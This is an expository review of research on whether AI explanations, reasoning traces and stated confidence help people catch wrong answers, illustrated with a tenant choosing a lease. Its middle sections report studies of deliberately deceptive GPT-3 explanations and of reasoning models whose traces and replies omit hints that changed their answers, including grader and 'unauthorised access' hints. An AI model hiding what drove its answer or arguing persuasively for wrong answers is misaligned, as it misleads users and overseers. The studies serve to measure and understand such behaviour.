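
False positives (FP) are wrong answers that had looked right, and true negatives (TN) are wrong answers that had already looked wrong. False negatives (FN) are right answers that had looked wrong, and true positives (TP) are right answers that had looked right. A judge who accepts every answer is correct about all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and so scores 0.5 however accurate the model is.

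Zhu and colleagues mostly used other language models as judges. They compared seven models on five sets of questions and found that the more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because judges were worse at spotting their errors. They also followed single models through training. Judges who saw the reasons given by Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, caught 71.7 per cent of its FP errors on school arithmetic after it was trained on example dialogues, and 60.2 per cent after preference training.

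The researchers suggest that preference training makes the reasons given for wrong answers more fluent and so removes signs of a mistake. Harder questions could also be responsible, since the errors a better model still makes may be inherently hard to spot.

They also tried rewriting the reasons in a clearer or more structured style, but the results were inconsistent. Adding information from outside the original reply worked better. For mathematics, the judges improved when the rewritten reasons showed where the model's other attempts at the same problem disagreed. For factual questions, they improved when a stronger model had checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The original reasons therefore often lacked the information needed to expose the error, so reading them more closely would not have been enough.

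A small study with people is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence. Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were correct in 127 of 152 judgements (83.6 per cent) without reasons and 123 of 152 (80.9 per cent) with them, a difference too small to show that the reasons did harm. The students had passed a mathematics test and could often work out the answer themselves, so they may have had less to gain from reasons than most users would.

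Sometimes every stated reason for a wrong answer is true. Fok and Weld describe an AI that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does praise the effects, but it goes on to call the film terrible. The lease recommendation could be wrong in a similar way if the landlord planned to cut the rent next year, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the landlord's plan.

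### Misleading explanations and the people who read them

For *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for true and false news headlines, so each headline had an honest explanation and a deliberately deceptive one. They ranked the results automatically for relevance, checked the facts and logic by hand, and kept 28 headlines. The experiment therefore tested selected explanations, such as a careful propagandist might use, rather than a typical sample of a chatbot's mistakes.

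The 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. Some rated headlines and others trivia. Some saw only the label "true" or "false", while others saw the label with an explanation. Each participant received both honest and deceptive feedback.

| Effect on belief in headlines, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
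|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Both effects of the explanation were statistically significant. The label alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the total change in each column. Many participants evidently moved towards the AI's verdict without being given any reasons, and a deceptive argument moved them further.

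Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may be partly due to the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but fall by three after a deceptive one.

Participants did notice some bad reasoning. An explanation is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The argument that a two-year lease is cheaper "because landlords always raise the rent after a year" is valid, although its premise is false, whereas "because the flat has a new kitchen" is invalid even if the kitchen is new. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, so invalid explanations added little or nothing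 to the effect of the label alone. For true headlines the difference was not significant. Readers can sometimes see that a reason has nothing to do with the conclusion, but they need relevant knowledge to reject a valid argument with a false premise.

Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people look past a tempting first answer, made no detectable difference. Participants who trusted AI more responded more strongly to deceptive labels, but the extra effect of adding an explanation was no larger for them than for others.

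GPT-3 is an old model, and current models argue much more coherently. They probably make fewer of the invalid arguments that participants discounted, but they also make fewer errors unless someone asks them to deceive.

### Looking for the flaw and acting on it

An explanation can also discourage people from looking further. Kim and colleagues invited participants to write a follow-up question for Theta. For right answers without sources, 71.4 per cent wrote one when the reply had no explanation and 28.2 per cent when it had one. For wrong answers, the figures were 65.3 and 27.6 per cent. Explanations reduced follow-up questions by about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

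Participants may not have read the explanations very closely. In replies without sources, an explanation added an average of two seconds per question when Theta was right and ten seconds when it was wrong. The correct explanation about Brazil was around 80 words, and most adults would need about 20 seconds to read that with any care. Participants may instead have read the explanations properly but spent less time thinking for themselves about the question.

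Participants could easily check by opening a source, but 189 of the 308 never did. Only 45 opened at least one source every time sources were available.

Participants in this experiment had little financial reason to check, since each received $3.75 whatever their score. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites earlier research that found people rely less on wrong answers when checking is more worthwhile. A tenant about to commit 27,600 in rent has a better reason to check than someone answering trivia for a fixed fee. But incentives don't solve the whole problem. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer and still found that explanations could make people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

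Even after opening a source, participants in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with Theta's wrong answers 63 per cent of the time. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, those who opened at least one answered correctly in 37.0 per cent of cases, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. Checking may not have caused this difference, because people who check may differ in other ways.

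Rejecting an answer is also easier when a question has only two options, because doubt about one suggests the other. Steyvers and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions that people who doubt a model's answer often lack the knowledge to replace it. Similarly, a tenant who distrusts the lease recommendation still has to choose a lease and may not know which one to choose instead.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

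In all the failures so far, the explanation gave people more to believe without making it much easier to check whether the answer was right. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. The AI's answer is that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a line drawn through the maze. Finding a route could mean trying every turning, but checking the line only means following it to see whether it crosses a wall. A person can therefore accept the AI's good routes quickly and save their effort for the mazes where it fails. This can work even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

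How useful a line drawn through a maze is depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest, a single line shows the length of only one route, and the person needs to see the shortest routes to all three. A lease recommendation is more like the maze with three exits. The total cost of the two-year lease is easy to check but does not show which lease is better. A useful explanation would also cover the cost of leaving early and what might happen to the rent.

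A flaw in an explanation does not prove the answer wrong. If the route an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, another route may still exist. A tenant who caught a chatbot overstating the savings from a two-year lease might reject the lease, even though it was still the cheaper option at the stated rents.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results where it did showed complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed it, and in those three, people had also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld did the sorting when the results were already known. Whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of degree, so knowing that an explanation helped could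 have made them more likely to classify it as allowing verification.

A stronger test would vary how easily people can check an answer and measure the effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came close by studying two very different tasks. One task was to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and the other was to answer LSAT questions. The participants were students with a background in science or engineering, and they earned more for each correct answer.

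Explanations did not make students more accurate on the puzzles. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation (a written rationale or a heat map). Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 students, those who saw a written rationale corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest share of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

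The results on the LSAT questions were quite different. Cohen and colleagues assigned 80 students to four groups and gave each student ten questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four.

| What students saw | Right AI answers adopted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
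| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made students more likely to adopt its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. The four-premise argument predicts both effects. Students who had these explanations were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60 per cent.

The gain in overall accuracy is large and statistically clear, but the gain in catching errors is less certain. With 20 students in a group and four wrong answers each, corrections rose from 22 out of 80 to 38, which is still less than half. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI help, so the experiment can't show whether students did better with the AI than they would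 have alone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that format may partly explain the difference between tasks. An LSAT question is a short argument in words, and so is its explanation, so a student can compare the two line by line. For a visual puzzle, the student has to translate sentences about shapes back into a picture. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. However, the tasks also used different models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the puzzle explanations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the possible causes.

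Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Those explanations were at most two sentences long, and their writers had made the arguments for wrong options sound like the arguments for right ones. They helped much less than ChatGPT-5's own explanations. This may be because a model explaining its own wrong answer leaves a gap in the argument that a motivated student can find, though nobody compared the two sets of explanations for such gaps. That difference would explain why explanations failed on LSAT questions in the older experiment and helped in the newer one.

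Radiologists can also compare an explanation with the evidence in front of them. In a randomised experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images. Some had no AI help. Others saw a diagnosis alone, a differential diagnosis (a comparison of several possible conditions), or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the AI, according to the trade report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. The differential diagnosis made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use that format themselves. In its account of the study, LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, suggests that the steps let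 doctors see the AI's assumptions and examine them critically.

Another radiology study published in August 2026 was less encouraging. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales for chest images made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues found something similar with trivia, although the readers in this study could look at the image themselves. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer incorrect suggestions, and expertise protected them more than confidence did.

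## Displayed reasoning: traces and summaries

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, usually in the first person and with false starts left in, so it looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. A tenant who opens the "thinking" panel and reads a comparison of the two rents will naturally assume the comparison produced the recommendation.

If the assumption holds, the tenant can learn from the trace why the chatbot recommended the longer lease, and therefore what would change its advice. Even if it doesn't, the arithmetic in the trace may help the tenant judge whether the advice is right.

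### Planting a cause and looking for it in the trace

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated account matches what led the model to its answer. Researchers test it by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the trace mentions it. They can't compare the account with the model's computation directly, because that computation consists of billions of arithmetic operations rather than sentences.

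Suppose the chatbot recommends the one-year lease. The tenant asks again in a new conversation and adds, "My brother, who is an accountant, thinks the two-year lease is better." This time the chatbot recommends the two-year lease. If the trace mentions only the rent, it omits the brother's opinion, which changed the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer trace was not a sign of fuller disclosure. The Anthropic researchers also studied reinforcement learning that made a model rely on hints more, and the traces acknowledged this reliance less than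 2 per cent of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects without a hint. It then answered every question six more times, each time with a different hint towards the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and examined the trace:

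Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent across 10,276 influenced answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation. In the two families where Young tested an older and a newer model, the newer one scored higher (89.9 against 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek, and 68.3 against 56.3 per cent for Qwen), but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

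These rates come from Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a judge. Young also scored the traces with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent any trace without them to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
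|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is too large to be noise. The phrase search accepted any trace that mentioned the professor's belief, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor and then argued for the option on other grounds. In the lease example, the trace might mention the brother's view and then justify the two-year lease entirely by the lower rent. Whether that counts as faithful depends on the definition, and Young did not check either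 method against human judgements.

The choice of hints matters too. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly double the Anthropic team's 39 per cent for a model of the same name. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because the rates depend on the hints and the judge, a claim that traces are "39 per cent faithful" means little without describing both. Some of the switches may not be due to the hint, since almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. But both studies found that traces omit something that changed the answer often enough to matter to someone relying on them.

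Young found the lowest rates for the hints that most resemble ordinary conversation. People often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or remind it of what it recommended last week, but they rarely give it a stolen answer key.

### What drops out between the trace and the screen

Most users see less than the full trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's app showed a summary, while Qwen's and Mistral's showed the raw trace. Users who don't open the reasoning panel see only the final reply.

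Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much the final reply leaves out. The study examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and searched the trace and the reply separately for words connected with the hint.

| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

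When the trace mentioned the hint, the reply left it out 63 per cent of the time. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of 819 traces but in none of its replies. When Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its trace, it usually mentioned it in the reply too.

Young suggests that training may teach models to leave such influences out of the reply, where they would look suspicious. Length is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. A reply to a multiple-choice question can be very short, while a trace of several thousand tokens has many more chances to include a word such as "expert" or "source", sometimes without referring to the hint. A person who read only the reply would usually not have learned about the hint.

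A summary is between the trace and the reply. Palod and colleagues print a trace beside its summary for one problem, the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. In the trace, DeepSeek-R1 uses a symmetry argument to remove the denominator, checks that the argument is valid, and integrates by parts to get (x² − 2) sin x + 2x cos x. It then evaluates this at the limits and gets π²/4 − 2.

The summary, which GPT-4o mini wrote, keeps the symmetry argument and the result, but it replaces the integration with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and omits the check on the symmetry argument. A student who knows some calculus could test the trace by differentiating the expression in x, but would have to redo the integration to test the summary. The summary is far easier to read, and it makes the solution look more direct than the trace does.

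If a summary doesn't mention the brother's opinion, the tenant can't tell whether the trace left it out or the summariser cut it. Neither of Young's studies measured how often summaries keep a trace's mention of a hint.

### Leaving out a cause and inventing one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so any account of it in sentences has to be selective. In the lease example, the brother's opinion may have been decisive even though the rent comparison also contributed to the answer. A trace that describes only the comparison would then be accurate but incomplete.

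To support this, Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80 per cent of the traces failed in every setting. They then gave the failed traces two other tests. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had been contributing to it. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and again checked whether the answer changed. Many of the failed traces passed one of these tests. More than 20 per cent passed the replacement test in many settings, and 60 per cent did in one. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the traces that the researchers could evaluate passed the forgetting test.

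*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also found that traces affect answers. The study used questions for which three models included a particular expected item in over 99 per cent of responses. Hints were then inserted into the trace to steer the model away from that item. With the hints, the Qwen models included it in fewer than 15 per cent of responses, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 26 or 44 per cent, depending on the hint.

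These experiments are good evidence that a trace can help cause an answer, but it can do so without accurately describing what caused that answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a trace that never mentions the hint. For example, the brother's opinion might lead the model to write a trace that dwells on rent and skips the cost of leaving early, and that trace might then lead the model to choose the two-year lease. Deleting the trace would change the answer, so the trace would pass the three-dots test, but the tenant would learn nothing from it about the brother's influence.

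Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 traces per question and kept the n traces whose answer switched to the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k traces from n, and the researchers average the result over questions. With the professor hint, this average reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Google's gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in tags or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, since extra attempts would not raise the average for a model that never reports an influence.

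That is a reasonable claim about what the model can produce, but it offers little reassurance to someone reading a single trace. If each trace has only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of 16 traces will mention it (1 − 0.87¹⁶).

Given this objection, a failed hint test shows only that the trace left something out, not that the stated reasons were made up. But the omission is still enough to mislead a tenant who wants to know whether the advice would change if the question changed. A tenant who never learns that the brother's opinion affected the advice won't think to ask again without mentioning it.

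### Reading causes off a trace

Even a complete trace would be useful as an account of the model only if people could tell which parts mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model that had correctly solved school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, it depended on the deleted sentence. Eighty graduates then saw a sentence with four earlier ones and had to pick the one it depended on.

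Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but the most popular answer was right on only 40 per cent of those questions. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8 per cent) than on Qwen's (20.9 per cent).

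One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. A man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depends on an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model goes on to something else. Another earlier sentence gives the distance and looks like the obvious choice, but deleting it makes no difference, presumably because the model can still read the distance in the problem.

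Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate traces rather than take them at face value. Their result is strong evidence that readers can't predict how a model will continue if a sentence is removed. But it doesn't show that readers are equally bad at judging whether the argument is sound. In the sprint example, the stated distance supports the final answer whether or not the sentence containing it caused the next one.

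### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people judge answers. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and showed each of them DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Most participants could not solve the problems, but they knew enough to follow an explanation. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

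The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw DeepSeek-R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The last two saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct, and the other saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

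| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |

The difference between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones measures how well they tell the two apart. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures fit this conclusion badly. People who saw the full trace told right from wrong answers as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation. Compared with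 people who saw only the answer, they accepted right answers much more often and wrong ones practically as often. If the trace had simply made people more willing to accept any answer, both rates should have risen.

Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but their own table shows that false trust was highest with no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its own. That is probably right, but participants still judged answers somewhat better with every form of explanation than with the answer alone.

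The statistical tests don't settle the matter, because the researchers compared each group only with the two-sided group. They never tested the trace against the answer alone. Of 12 comparisons on accuracy and acceptance rates, two were significant at the 5 per cent level:

- People who saw only the answer were less likely to judge it correctly than people who saw the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032).
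- People who saw the one-sided explanation were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.73, p = 0.017).

The trace and the two-sided explanation did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.93) or in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.14). Even the first of the significant results is fragile, because the paper's simpler estimate of the same gap in accuracy is 7.3 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

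The missing comparison would probably have been inconclusive too. Discrimination was 14.8 points higher with the full trace than with the answer alone, and the margin of error is about 19 points either way, by a rough calculation that treats all the judgements as independent. The experiment is too small to show that traces help, but it doesn't support the claim that they make people worse at judging answers. Its best-supported finding about wrong answers is that people accept more of them after hearing only one side than after hearing both.

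Participants also reported how well they knew each problem. When they said they couldn't solve it, accuracy was 58.9 per cent with the trace, 56.7 per cent with the two-sided explanation and 46.7 per cent with the answer alone. When they thought they might solve it with more time, accuracy was slightly higher with the two-sided explanation than with the trace (64.0 against 61.7 per cent), and only a little higher with the summary than with the answer alone (51.8 against 47.4 per cent). These subgroups are smaller still, so the order of the formats within them may be due to chance.

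### Helpful-looking traces

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of one-sided explanations, 72.4 per cent of two-sided ones, 64.0 per cent of summaries and 56.5 per cent of full traces. The one-sided explanations, which people found most helpful for understanding DeepSeek-R1, came from a different model that had been given the answer and told to defend it. The full traces, which came last, were the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer. A clear argument for an answer evidently makes people feel that they know where the answer came from, whether or not they do.

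Participants also accepted answers more often when they rated the trace helpful. People in the trace group accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose trace they called helpful, and 11 of the 49 whose trace they called unhelpful (calculated from the published percentages). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

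Still, the ratings were only partly rationalisation. About 56 per cent of the answers with "unhelpful" traces were wrong, compared with 45 per cent of those with "helpful" ones. People may have noticed real problems in the traces, such as unfinished steps or changes of direction. Similarly, participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A summary that tidies up a trace could remove these clues.

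### When the user knows something the model does not

A trace can't reveal a mistake caused by the model's lack of a relevant fact. If the tenant expects to move for work next year and hasn't told the chatbot, the trace may show a flawless comparison of the rents and still lead to the wrong lease. The tenant then has to give the expected move its proper weight against an argument that doesn't account for it.

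Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, set up this situation with 752 online participants, who played hiring managers. Candidates had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined the correct decision:

log-odds of hiring = constant + 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × fit

Participants did not see the formula and had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions. For each candidate, they made a first decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision. During the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, which has the most weight in the formula, and the researchers told them the AI did not have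 it.

One group saw the recommendation without reasoning, one saw a single paragraph of reasoning, and one saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, participant had the extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the two halves | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

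With the extra fact, participants in every group agreed with the AI less often and decided more accurately. But those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more than those who saw none (p < 0.001 for both lengths), and their accuracy improved less (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive). Tripling the number of paragraphs barely changed agreement, so most of the effect came from showing any reasoning at all.

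The effects are statistically clear but small. Agreement with the AI rose by 4.0 to 4.4 points, or a little under one extra decision over 20 candidates. The accuracy gain from participants' extra fact shrank by 2.0 or 3.2 points, or roughly half a decision, and they kept more than four-fifths of it. The phrase "crowds out" in the paper's title makes the loss sound much larger.

Part of the smaller gain also reflects a higher starting point. The gain is the difference between the two halves, and Chen and colleagues report that showing the reasoning made participants modestly more accurate in the first half, when agreeing with the AI was usually sensible. A smaller gain therefore doesn't have to mean worse decisions in the second half.

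The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning before participants read it. The rewritten version gave three reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person, as if the writer were working it out in the moment. This is close to a one-sided explanation in the style of a trace. It resembles what many apps display, but the rewriting could remove signs of doubt that a raw trace might contain.

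Two of the ten past candidates in the AI's sample prompt had identical ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but the company had hired one and rejected the other. This gave reason for doubt, because it suggests that something besides education and experience mattered. The paper's sample of extensive reasoning leaves this out. It lists three ways the current candidate resembles people the company turned down and ends with a rejection.

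The task was so simple that it is hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. The participants knew exactly which fact the AI lacked, had practised using it and could read it as a number on the screen. A tenant may not realise that a possible move is relevant or that the chatbot hasn't allowed for it, so persuasive reasoning could do more damage. On the other hand, people may disregard an invented personality score more readily than a move they have good reason to expect. Participants also couldn't reply to the AI, whereas a tenant can tell the chatbot about the job and ask for the comparison again.

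## Recommendations: confidence, missing knowledge and the adviser's interests

A recommendation is a claim about what a particular person should do, so whether it is good advice depends on that person's aims, circumstances and tolerance for risk as well as on the facts. Even if a two-year lease costs less over two years for everyone the landlord offers it to, "Take the two-year lease" may be bad advice for some of them.

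Suppose the longer lease has a break clause, so the tenant can leave after twelve months by paying 2,300, or two months' rent.

| | Two-year lease | One-year lease | Effect of choosing two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant stays 24 months | 27,600 | 28,800 | Saves 1,200 |
| Tenant leaves after 12 months | 13,800 + 2,300 = 16,100 | 14,400 | Loses 1,700 |

Let q be the chance that the tenant moves out after a year. Then:

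Expected saving = 1,200 × (1 − q) − 1,700 × q = 1,200 − 2,900q

This is zero when q is 1,200/2,900, or about 41 per cent. The two-year lease is cheaper on average if the tenant's chance of moving is below that, and the one-year lease is cheaper if it is above. Without the break clause, the possible loss would be 13,200 and the threshold about 8 per cent.

The chatbot can calculate the threshold if it has the terms of the lease, but only the tenant can estimate q, because the tenant knows about the job applications, the relationship in another city or the parent who may soon need care. A rough estimate is enough if it is far from the threshold of 41 per cent, as 10 or 70 per cent would be.

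Tolerance for risk matters most near the threshold. At a 30 per cent chance of moving, the longer lease saves 330 on average, but a tenant who does move loses 1,700 while also paying for the move. A tenant with savings might accept that risk, while one without could sensibly refuse it. A tenant's aims can also outweigh the calculation. A parent with a child at the local school may want the longer lease even if it costs more, because the landlord can't decline to renew it after a year.

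A chatbot that knows none of this can still give sound advice by recommending the two-year lease unless the tenant has at least a four in ten chance of moving. If the recommendation is unconditional, the tenant has to notice that something is missing. The hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang suggests that even people who know exactly which fact the AI lacks may give that fact slightly too little weight after reading the AI's reasoning.

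### Stated confidence

If the chatbot adds that it is highly confident, the statement seems to apply to both the figure of 1,200 and the claim that the longer lease suits this tenant. But the chatbot may have good grounds for confidence only in the figure.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to an AI's statements of confidence when the question has one right answer. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw an AI's suggestion, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had got about 26 per cent right.

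The stated confidence was a good guide in eight cases, where it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. It was misleading in seven cases and medium in the other five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points where the stated confidence was a good guide and by 2 points where it was misleading.

The researchers also scored two kinds of mistake. The automation bias score compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The conservatism bias score compares how often people stayed wrong after right advice with how often they corrected themselves. Both scores are odds ratios, so a score above 1 means the mistake was more common than the good outcome.

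| AI's stated confidence | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

High confidence from the AI made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and low confidence made them reject right advice. The second effect is more striking, because most participants who started with a wrong answer rejected a correct suggestion if the AI sounded unsure, while most who started with the right answer kept it even when the AI was confidently wrong.

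Participants rated the AI as slightly less useful when its stated confidence was misleading (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). Partly for this reason, Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when it was misleading. A simpler explanation is that they followed the stated confidence. Correct advice given with low confidence counts as misleading by definition, so people who discount low-confidence advice will do worse in the misleading cases without sensing anything wrong. Participants also rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87), yet the confidence level matched whether the advice was right in only eight of 15 cases, barely better than chance.

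All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same confidence attached to each, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles. The low score for medium confidence is especially uncertain because it comes from at most five puzzles. The general pattern is more credible because it fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that wording about certainty helps people only when it is accurate.

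Understating confidence therefore has a drawback too. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. This is plausible when the AI is much better than the user at the task and the user tends to ignore its advice. But it also makes people more likely to accept the AI's errors, and the tenant cannot tell whether a chatbot's confidence has been exaggerated.

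### Explanations that reduce and increase harmful switches

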